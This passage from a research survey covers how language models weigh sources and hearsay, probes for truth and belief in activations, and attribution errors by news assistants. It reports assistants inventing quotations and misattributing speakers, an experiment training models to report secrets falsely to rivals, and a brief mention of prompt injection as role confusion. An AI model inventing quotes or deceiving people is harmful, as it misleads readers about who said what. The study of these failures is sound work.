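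Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the falsehoods less often than smaller ones. Finetuning models as assistants usually had the same effect, but it made Qwen3 8B follow them more often. Because every claim contradicted something the model had already learned, the experiment measures how wording can override that knowledge. It can't show how models treat hearsay about unfamiliar subjects, where people depend on it most.

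### Named news sites

Readers should change their minds more in response to a newspaper they know is careful than to one they know invents stories. This is called source discernment. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* using questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973.

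The model first gave its own answer, *P*₁. The researchers then told it that a named news site "said the answer is" some number, which they had made by multiplying the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. The model answered again, giving *P*₂. The size of the update and the model's source discernment were

Δ = |*P*₁ − *P*₂| and source discernment = ρ(Δ, *R*),

where *R* is the site's reliability score and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. This is close to 1 if the largest changes follow the most reliable sites, and 0 if the two are unrelated. There were 132 sites, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable ones at each of three levels of popularity. Their scores combined several existing ratings of news sites.

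Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Even an ideal judge of sources would score below 1, because the size of an update also depends on how far the claim is from the first answer. To control for this, the researchers also compared trials with the same question and multiplier. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites 51% to 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

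Which site was the source had little effect on the models. Popularity had about twice the influence of reliability, but both correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness, but the correlations are too small to say that the models trusted famous sites.

The models were also not good at judging the claims themselves. In 21% of trials, a wrong answer moved closer to the truth, and in 22% it moved further away. In another 8%, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Newer and larger models did better on this. GPT-5, the best of them, kept 92% of its correct answers when shown a conflicting claim, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 53%. Yet GPT-5's source discernment was only 0.03. One explanation the researchers offer is that better reasoning helps a model recognize implausible numbers but not identify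 careful websites. The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Low source discernment could mean that models don't know which sites are reliable, or that they know but don't use that knowledge. To find out, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before updating. The ratings correlated with the real scores at 0.41, so the models had a moderately good idea of which sites were reliable. Source discernment was 0.09 when measured against the real scores and 0.46 against the models' own ratings.

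The models therefore acted on their own ratings to a fair extent, and scored poorly partly because the ratings were inaccurate, though this doesn't make inaccuracy the larger fault. By a rough calculation, a model would score about 0.4 if it used its present ratings perfectly, and about 0.46 if its ratings were perfect but it used them as it does now. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the failure to apply the ratings "substantial" as well. Models may also not consider a site's reliability until asked, since asking them to rate the site was enough to improve their scores. Telling them to update like a Bayesian also improved source discernment, but made them abandon more correct answers.

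The prompt was also ambiguous. When a user writes "this site said the answer is 40", a model might treat the user's report of what the site said as unreliable, which would make the site's own reliability irrelevant. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. In one version, they stated in the prompt that the model had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. In another, they presented the claim as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar, so distrust of the user probably doesn't explain the low scores, at least in these two smaller models.

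Models respond to the quality of a source when the prompt makes it obvious. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence for the right answer to science questions, either from a reputable authority or from an anonymous post. Both models were more confident with the reputable source. They handled weak evidence less well. When the right answer came from a guess or a vague memory, GPT-4o still used it, even though the text gave no good reason to trust it. The model's accuracy rose from 73% to 88%, while its stated confidence fell slightly, from 93% to 90%.

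Repetition can undo a model's preference for better sources. In work that Jhang summarises, Schuster and colleagues (2026) showed models two conflicting documents with labelled sources. The models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but the preference reversed when the less credible source's claim appeared several times. Repeating a claim adds no independent evidence, but people make a similar mistake. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people rate statements as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard them before.

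### Experts, majorities and stated reliability

In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. For each question, they picked one wrong option and told the model that somebody had chosen it, describing that source instead of naming it. They counted how often a model that had been right without the hint switched to that option.

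The models switched to the same wrong option 41.1% of the time when it was attributed to "a subject expert" and 12.5% when it was attributed to "most people who saw this question". All four models followed the expert more than any other source, at rates from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma. The small differences between the other sources may mean little, because each source had only one wording and the researchers didn't report how often an irrelevant sentence would cause a switch. The gap between experts and majorities is too large for these limitations to explain.

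Following an expert can be reasonable. When an irrelevant sentence replaced the hint, the models were right on 50% of the questions they answered. Accuracy fell to 30% when the expert was wrong and rose to 85% when the expert was right. At those rates, listening to the expert improves accuracy overall if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time. A real expert should be right far more often than that, so a model that never deferred would do worse in ordinary use, even though it would do better in this test. For the majority, the threshold is about 18%.

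In another condition, the prompt included the source's reliability: "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option X." The table shows how often each model switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
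| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the number and Claude somewhat. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 32B hardly responded to it, although Qwen switched about three times as often as GPT-5.4. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so these rates may not hold for models that can reason about the hint.

### Track records and grounds

People also learn whom to trust by watching who turns out to be right. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of forecasts from an imaginary village. Each week, two men predicted which of two levels the river would reach. One was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10.

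Laplace's rule, which adds one success and one failure to each forecaster's record, gives a rough standard for the right answer. By this rule, the better forecaster's next prediction has a 19 in 22 chance of being right, or 86%, and the other's has a 50% chance. If both river levels are equally likely beforehand, a reader should be about 36 percentage points more confident in a prediction from the better forecaster. The difference was 38 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41 for Qwen3.5 27B, but only 19 for GPT-5 and 16 for Llama 3.3 70B.

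These models could weigh a source's reliability when they were given evidence of it. That supports the view that models have trouble with news sites partly because they lack information about how reliable the sites are. GPT-5, which was tested in both experiments, responded to the forecasters' record but scored near zero on news sites.

Guan then tested whether a forecaster's record affected the models' confidence in other claims, such as whether a summer fever came from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models were 18 to 30 points more confident in a natural cause when the better forecaster endorsed it. For a spiritual cause, the difference was at most 6 points. This may be partly because the models gave spirits almost no chance to begin with. But when the prompt described a world in which spirits exist, the gap between natural and spiritual causes remained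 in four of the five models.

The forecaster's explanation of how he knew also mattered. In one version he read the river's level from a marked post, and in another a river spirit told him. His record was the same in both, but every model gave his word less weight on natural causes when he cited the spirit, by 5 to 18 points. Models can therefore consider a speaker's grounds as well as his past accuracy when the prompt supplies both.

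In two other experiments, Guan compared the models with data from people. In the first, people from 24 countries had rated obscure New-Age statements on a seven-point scale, and found them more credible from a scientist (4.3) than from a spiritual leader (3.7). Models either favored the spiritual leader or rated the two about equally, whether they answered as themselves or in the role of a participant. When Guan replaced the New-Age terms with physics terms like "entropy", most models switched to favoring the scientist. The physics versions were just as meaningless, so the models seem to have matched the speaker to the vocabulary. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other statements might give a different result.

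In the second, an expert who shared a belief admitted that how it worked was "a mystery". People lost 0.6 points of confidence in religious beliefs and 1.1 points in scientific ones. Models that answered as those people started from about the same confidence, but lost 1.0 to 1.6 points in scientific beliefs and almost none in religious ones.

### What would the right discount be?

Few of these experiments can show whether a model gives a report the right amount of weight, because that requires either measuring how much weight people give it or calculating how much the evidence justifies.

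| Experiment | What it compares the models with |
|---|---|
| Turkish suffixes | The choices of 75 native speakers |
| "Someone said that" | Human labels for the direction of each update, but not its size |
| Nineteen expressions | The true answer and the other expressions |
| News sites | The rule that reliable sites should count for more |
| Experts and stated reliability | The correct answer, but no standard for when to defer |
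| Scientists and spiritual leaders | People's ratings of the same statements |

Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, who agreed with the rule for news sites and said they would trust and use a model less if it broke the rule. The survey didn't test how well people would do themselves, and someone who had never heard of most of the 132 sites might also score near zero.

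For anonymous hearsay, the right discount depends on how believable the speaker is. Let π be the probability of the extra sentence before anyone mentions it, and *c* its probability once someone has said it. If the remark matters only because it may be true, a reader should keep this share of the movement that certainty would have produced:

(*c* − π) / (1 − π).

Suppose the sentence had a 20% chance of being true, and hearing someone say it raises that to 90%. The reader should then keep 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88%, of the movement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 86% in Jhang's experiment, so its average discount would suit a speaker it believed about nine times in ten. That seems reasonable for a casual remark about an everyday scene but much too generous for a rumour about a company's finances, and a reader can't tell from the word "someone" which kind of speaker is meant.

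On this account, a report should move the reader away from the reported sentence only if it makes that sentence less likely. This can happen in real conversation, because a remark can reveal more than its content. For example, a guest who hears "someone said that the milk is fine" may start to wonder about the milk. But Jhang's prompts gave no such background, so the extra wrong-way moves are probably either noise or errors.

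A similar calculation applies to multiple-choice questions. Let *q* be the model's confidence in its own answer and *r* the source's accuracy. Suppose that a source which is wrong is equally likely to pick any wrong option, and that the model thinks its own alternatives equally likely. The odds that the source's option is right, rather than the model's, are then

*r*(1 − *q*) / [*q*(1 − *r*)].

This is greater than 1 exactly when *r* is greater than *q*, so the model should switch when the source is more likely to be right than the model is. If it is told that a source is right 90% of the time, it should keep its own answer only if it is more than 90% sure. Gemma's behaviour fits this rule fairly well. Qwen3 32B's almost constant rate would make sense only if the model were nearly always either less than 20% sure or more than 90% sure.

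Whether GPT-5.4 switched answers too rarely is harder to judge. It got only 46% of the questions right without a hint, so confidence above 90% can't have been justified for most of its answers, though it may have been for many of the correct ones. The prompt was also its only evidence that the source was correct 90% of the time, and doubt about that claim would be a reason to defer less. Ravikiran and Vohra accordingly don't claim to have shown that any of the four models deferred too much or too little.

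## What do a model's activations reveal about who asserted what?

Researchers examine a model's activations as well as its answers because the answers can't show whether the model missed a claim's source or registered the source but didn't use it. From the activations, they can recover whether a simple statement is true and what each character in a short story believes. They have less evidence that models represent a claim's truth separately from whether its author vouches for it. Nearly all of this work uses open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, since outsiders can't read the activations of the leading commercial models.

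### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Using a linear probe takes five steps:

1. The researcher collects statements and labels each one, such as "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false).
2. The model reads each statement, and the researcher records its activations at one layer and one position, often the final full stop. In Llama 3.1 8B this gives a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers.
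3. An algorithm looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make *p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).
4. The probe labels a statement "true" if *p* is above 0.5.
5. The researcher freezes the weights and measures how often the probe is right about held-out statements, which played no part in its training.

For example, if a model had only two activations, *h* = (2, −1), and the probe had *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the weighted sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and *p* would be about 0.82. Moving *h* in the direction of *w* raises *p*. When the labels are "true" and "false", researchers call the direction of *w* a truth direction.

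The held-out test is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred statements perfectly even if their labels are random. Two common controls are to train a second probe on shuffled labels and to train a classifier on the words instead of the activations, which measures how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels. To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers change.

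### Truth, belief and endorsement

For a sentence like "Ana said that *p*", the key test is whether probes can recover three properties separately: whether *p* is true, whether Ana believes it, and whether the author endorses it. In a dataset of plain, true statements by sincere authors, these properties always occur together, so a probe trained on it could be detecting any of the three.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed how misleading this can be. Models received a secret bit, 0 or 1, and had to report it truthfully to allies and report the opposite to rivals. With allies, the bit and the required answer were identical, so a probe trained on those conversations couldn't tell them apart. Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On conversations between a version of Gemma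 2 9B and its rivals, the probe scored 0.006. It ranked the bits almost exactly backwards, as a probe for the required answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the bit was still readable from the activations. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, but adding more ally-only examples would not have removed the ambiguity.

Varying the three properties independently solves the problem with "Ana said that *p*." Ana can say *p* without believing it, so verbs of belief make a cleaner test.

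| Sentence | Does Ana hold the claim? | Does the author vouch for it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana rightly believes that Canberra is Australia's capital." | Yes | Yes |
| "Ana believes that Canberra is Australia's capital." | Yes | No |
| "Ana wrongly denies that Canberra is Australia's capital." | No | Yes |
| "Ana denies that Canberra is Australia's capital." | No | No |

Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" makes the claim false without changing either answer, which gives all eight combinations. The held-out sentences would need new names, facts and wording, such as "Ana has yet to learn that", because a probe could otherwise rely on the words "rightly" and "wrongly". An intervention could then test whether changing the activations for Ana's belief changes the model's answers about Ana but not its answers about Australia. Most published experiments vary only one or two of these properties.

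### Truth directions

In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that true and false statements separate along a line in the activations of Llama 2 models. They found the direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe based on this direction, trained on statements about cities and their negations, classified negated statements about Spanish–English translations with 96% accuracy in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on the wording alone gets 50% on the same test, so vocabulary doesn't explain this result. Marks and Tegmark also made the model more likely to call a false statement true by shifting its activations along the direction.

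Truth probes often fail on material unlike their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that earlier probes failed on negated sentences, and Bürger and colleagues argued in 2024 that models represent truth in a plane rather than along a single line. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites 2025 work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, but not between very different ones. This result suggests that models have several representations related to truth.

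A truth direction may start out as information about the source. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The truth of the first statement therefore helped predict the next, and the model developed a truth direction. In further runs, the direction still emerged, though more slowly, when 99.9% of statements were true. This fits Joshi and colleagues' hypothesis that models group truthful authors together. On this account, the model has learned something like "this text comes from a writer who gets things right", which helps it predict text even if it never evaluates a claim on its own merits.

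### Whose opinion does a probe find?

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without any labels. It uses pairs of opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the same question, and looks for a probe that satisfies

*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) = 1,

where *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ are the activations for the two answers. A second condition pushes one score towards 1 and the other towards 0. Truth meets both conditions, because exactly one of the answers is right.

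Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that many properties other than truth meet the conditions that unsupervised probes use to find it. If a character called Alice has answered the question, exactly one of the two answers agrees with hers, so a probe for Alice's opinion can satisfy the conditions just as well. They tested this by adding to film reviews Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive, chosen regardless of what it said. The unsupervised probes found Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) summarises the objection by saying that such probes fail when truth is not the most prominent feature.

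Labels avoid this particular problem if they don't coincide with Alice's opinions. The experiment is also good evidence that models represent attributed opinions, since the probes could hardly have detected Alice's view if the activations didn't encode it.

### When other text comes first

Schouten and colleagues tested whether a truth probe's score for a statement depends on the sentences before it. They trained probes on statements alone, then added premises that supported or contradicted the statements. For grade-school science questions in Llama 2 7B, the average score was 0.49 without premises, 0.71 after supporting ones and 0.31 after contradicting ones. Irrelevant text also changed the score. Random characters in place of the premises moved it about 68% as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 79% as much.

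Schouten and colleagues also varied whether the prompt endorsed a premise. In one set of examples, the model read a description of a picture it couldn't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and then the statement "The children are wet". The prompt called the description either correct or incorrect.

| Text before a statement that the description supports | Average probe score | Score from the model's own answers |
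|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Description called "correct" | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Description called "incorrect" | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Rejecting a description should not make its consequences more likely. In this small 2023 model, mentioning the children in the water had the same effect whether or not the prompt endorsed the description, and the model's own answers showed the same failure. For the science questions, however, the word "incorrect" reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.54. Those premises were true, so the remaining increase may reflect the model's knowledge of them. Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of another model, OLMo 7B, and found that the one trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or rejected a premise.

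In Llama 2 13B, moving the activations for a supporting premise towards "false" lowered the score of the statement that followed from it by up to about 10 percentage points. The model therefore seems to use this direction, at least partly, to infer what follows from a text.

Context also changes the truth direction itself, according to Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*. For each statement, they instructed a model to start an answer supporting it and another refuting it, and subtracted the activations for the false answer from those for the true one. They did this with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. If *v*₁ and *v*₀ are the two differences, the angle between them is

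θ = arccos[(*v*₁ · *v*₀) / (|*v*₁| |*v*₀|)].

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was near 90° in the early layers and smallest in the middle ones. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In three of the models, the angle for contradicting passages also widened again in later layers. But swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both *v*₁ and *v*₀ and leave the angle unchanged, so the result might reflect how the model prepares to support or refute a claim, as well as how it represents truth.

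Another speaker's assertion can have a similar effect. Tran (2026) reports that in *Not One Belief*, Sarkar and colleagues had two language models collaborate in a dialogue and found that one model's assertion could shift the other's representation of whether a proposition was true. This shift may be the right response to a trustworthy partner, but a change in the truth direction alone doesn't preserve who made the claim.

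### Claims that are neither true nor false

A model given the sentence "the bridge is closed" usually has too little information to determine whether it is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that probes should allow for claims that a model's knowledge neither supports nor rules out. They tested 16 models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

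Standard probes often labelled these statements true or false with high confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" and combined their scores. This method was more accurate and transferred better between subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so a low truth score doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a claim as false.

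Adding the "true" direction to a model's activations at the strongest setting, just before the model completed a statement, affected the correct completion 0.44 standard deviations more than a random one of the same length. The difference was only 0.16 for Marks and Tegmark's kind of probe.

The "neither" signal could be useful for hearsay, since a reader often has no independent evidence about what someone else reports. But every "neither" statement contained made-up words, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the method needs testing on more natural examples. One such test would use ordinary-looking sentences about events that happened after a model's training ended, which its training data would not cover.

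### What each character believes

In 2024 Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang looked for two points of view in the same activations, using short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. "The jug contains oat milk" is then true from Noor's perspective but false from an all-knowing observer's. According to Schouten and colleagues, linear probes decoded both perspectives accurately, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions improved the model's answers about what characters believe.

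This is the clearest evidence that models can represent what a person believes separately from the facts. But the narrator in such stories is always right, so they can't show whether a probe for the observer's view detects what is true or what the narrator asserts.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can retrieve a character's belief to answer a question. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model gives each character, object and drink an internal marker based on its order of appearance. When asked what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the model uses the markers for Bob and the bottle to find the marker for the drink, then uses that marker to retrieve the word "beer". If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model creates another marker for that relation and uses it to add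 Bob's action to Carla's beliefs. The evidence for these steps comes from interventions on the activations, which makes it stronger than a probe's accuracy alone.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models look up stated facts about named people by order of mention. Reordering the facts without changing them tended to reverse the difference in the models' activations between questions about different people. The researchers tested this in detail on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found the same signs in eleven more.

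In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) tried to read whole facts from a model's activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their probes are meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Detecting the words alone can't show who has which job, because the same words could appear in a text where Laura is the nurse. The researchers therefore also looked for a part of the activations where words that belong together have similar representations.

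In principle, the same method could recover Said(Ana, "the bridge is closed"). But a whole claim is more complex than a job title, and the records would need to handle cases where Ana changes her mind or quotes Ben. A model could also use a marker based on order to find what Ana said without representing how reliable she is.

Models have to track who is speaking in conversations as well as in stories. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that a model's internal representation of who is speaking depends more on the style of the text than on the labels that mark each role.

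### Playing a role

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that an invisible aether carries light waves, as many people believed in Darwin's time. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such a role changes what truth probes find. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B fifteen historical personas and compared falsehoods each persona would have accepted with falsehoods on similar topics that it would have rejected.

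They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Telling the model to play a character, or giving it examples of the character's answers, changed what it said but had little effect on the scores. Three kinds of further training had different effects in Llama:

| Training | Rise in probe score for falsehoods | Falsehoods defended when challenged | Falsehoods used in later reasoning |
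|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on a character's values and self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The researchers measured defence rates by having the model assert a falsehood and then asking, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Training on bad medical advice produces broad misbehaviour, as Wang and colleagues also found with wrong advice. The falsehoods in that row were different, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. The rise of 0.28 was for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people behind them.

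In light role-play, then, the model produces the words as if reading from a worksheet, and its other answers don't depend on them. Deeper training reduces the difference between the role and the model's other behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction for "this persona would accept it" was at almost exactly a right angle to the truth direction. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to a right angle, so this result is expected if the model represents the persona's opinion separately from the truth.

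The probe may measure more than truth, though. After Llama was trained on in-character answers, the falsehoods that the personas would have accepted scored 0.43. The training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. Many people once believed these plausible claims, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have been partly measuring plausibility or how often people repeat a claim.

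They also had to retrain the probe after each kind of further training, because the truth direction had moved. Jayabahu found that retraining can itself create differences. On one version of a prompt, a retrained probe scored 0.080 and a frozen one 0.986 on the same conversations. For the models trained on bad advice, Sturgeon and colleagues also checked the original probe and found equal or larger rises, so retraining doesn't explain that result.

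### After the user replies

Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was right, then applied it without retraining to the model's next answer, after the user had replied. Qwen2.5 7B gave 81 wrong answers that stayed wrong when the user asked it to answer again. On held-out questions, the probe's average score for these answers rose by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a probe that measured truth should have kept scoring them low. The average rose by the same amount when the user told the model that its wrong answer was correct.

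Tran concludes that in this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. Llama 3 8B showed smaller rises, of 0.20 and 0.12. The rise had appeared in all 24 combinations of model and question set when the probe scored questions from its own training set, but with held-out questions it did not replicate in the other four models Tran checked.

The probe also became worse at recognising correct answers when the user argued for a wrong one, with its AUROC on held-out questions falling from 0.85 to 0.65. Both results could also arise simply because a probe trained on first answers works poorly on later ones. Its scores would then drift towards the middle, which would raise the low scores of wrong answers. Tran didn't alter the activations, so the experiment can't show whether the model uses this signal to choose its answer.

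A truth probe may detect what the current speaker is committed to instead of what is true, which is a risk for attribution. The two often coincide in a model's first answer, and the difference appears only when the model keeps asserting something false.

### Context, memory and training order

Probes can sometimes detect whether a model's answer came from context or from parametric knowledge. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), Tighidet and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted what the models had learned, and found that activations in the middle layers helped predict which source a model would use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Minder, Du and colleagues found a single direction in one layer that controls this choice. Changing the activations along it made the model rely more on the prompt or more on its parametric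 knowledge.

In prompts like these, the context is usually wrong and the model's memory is right. A probe trained to detect that the answer came from the context could therefore be detecting that the answer is false, just as Jayabahu's probe for the secret bit could be detecting the required answer. Researchers can separate the two by adding questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the context is right. When context and memory agree, researchers can't tell from the answer where it came from, and both may have contributed.

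Activations can also carry information about when a model learned something. In *Fresh in Memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts about named entities, one set after another. The average activations for the six sets lay along a straight line in the order of training. A probe could distinguish entities from early and late sets with about 90% accuracy, including entities that weren't in the probe's training data. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of the activations didn't seem to explain this.

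Such a trace resembles a clue people use in source monitoring, such as remembering that they heard a rumour last week. It shows when the model learned a claim but not who made it. Developers normally mix documents by many authors throughout pretraining, so two claims learned at the same time usually have nothing else in common. The trace could identify a source only if developers had trained the model on that source's documents together.

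## How often do deployed systems drop or misassign the speaker?

In 2025, journalists checked 2,709 answers about the news from four AI assistants. They found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of the answers, and significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 that quoted someone directly. Each figure combines several kinds of error.

The figures come from BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the BBC ran with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It includes examples of four errors that are worth separating:

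- **Wrong person.** ChatGPT reported that Volodymyr Zelensky had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The words came from Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister.
- **A report turned into fact.** Copilot stated that NATO membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra.
- **An invented quotation.** Perplexity quoted a spokesperson for Birmingham City Council on a strike by refuse collectors. The BBC couldn't find the words in the cited article or anywhere else.
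- **The wrong document.** Gemini credited the Canadian broadcaster CBC with a claim about the Los Angeles fires, but linked to an article from NPR, an American one.

A check for one of these errors can miss another. The article ChatGPT cited contained the words "balanced and fair", so software that searched it for the quotation would have found nothing wrong.

### News answers

In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues across all four assistants.

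| Problem | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 2,709 answers |
| Accuracy of direct quotations | 12% | 1,053 answers with a direct quotation |
| Separating opinion from fact | 6% | 2,709 answers |
| Adding opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% | 2,221 answers that referred to its content |

The quotation figure covers both altered words and correct words attributed to the wrong person. It amounts to about 126 answers, or just under 5% of those the journalists rated.

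The sourcing figure is a poor measure of misassigned speakers, because it also counts irrelevant links and answers with no links. Gemini accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, typically by writing "according to" a broadcaster and then linking to a different outlet or to nothing. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers.

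Each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which BBC/EBU suggest may have led Gemini to mention the broadcaster without linking to its articles. Most people probably don't word their questions that way, so Gemini's rate in ordinary use may have been lower.

Some answers attributed claims to broadcasters that hadn't made them. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of climate change and forest fires, when ZDF was reporting the view of Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, although the criticism came from other people. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one, even though the broadcaster had made no claim either way.

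ChatGPT also misquoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT probably extended the quotation marks to include the journalists' words "trade war".

Significant quotation problems ranged from 2% to 25% between broadcasters, and opinions presented as fact from 1% to 17%. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, and some journalists may have been stricter than others. The broadcasters also have an interest in how assistants treat their work. However, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and also found all of them bad at citing news.

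The BBC had run its own earlier round in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of assistants' answers in the BBC's samples that had problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The samples were small (362 answers and then 237), and the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures, and reported that 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey now used chatbots for news. During the study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so current assistants may do better or worse.

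### Attributions left out of summaries

Lost attributions are hard to count because a summary has to leave things out. If it omits a claim along with its source, it misleads nobody about who said what. A useful measure would count only the claims that the summary keeps:

loss rate = *U* / *K*,

where *K* is the number of attributed claims that the summary repeats and *U* is the number of those it repeats without a source. Suppose an article has 15 attributed claims and the summary repeats five, two of them without a source. The loss rate is 40%, although 12 of the 15 attributions have gone. Researchers could count lost hedges, such as "may" or "reportedly", in the same way. The 6% figure for opinion and fact in the news study is not a loss rate, because it is a share of all answers, including those with no opinions to attribute.

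Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, measured something closer to this. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, thousands of quotations from real authors. In one prompt they asked for the author, and in another for a brief summary of the context in which the quotation was written. In some runs they also supplied the author's name, in a list of five quotations with their authors.

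One study found widespread "suppression", its term for leaving the author out of a summary, even when the prompt contained the author's name. All 11 models left out White authors less often than other authors, although the researchers had matched the groups for fame. In one case, GPT-5.1 identified Alice Walker when asked who wrote a quotation, but didn't mention her when asked for its context.

Not every omission was a fault, because the models had to answer in one sentence, and a sentence can describe the context of a quotation without naming its author. When the name was in the prompt, the measure also counted answers that named the wrong author, so it mixes dropped attributions with misassigned ones.

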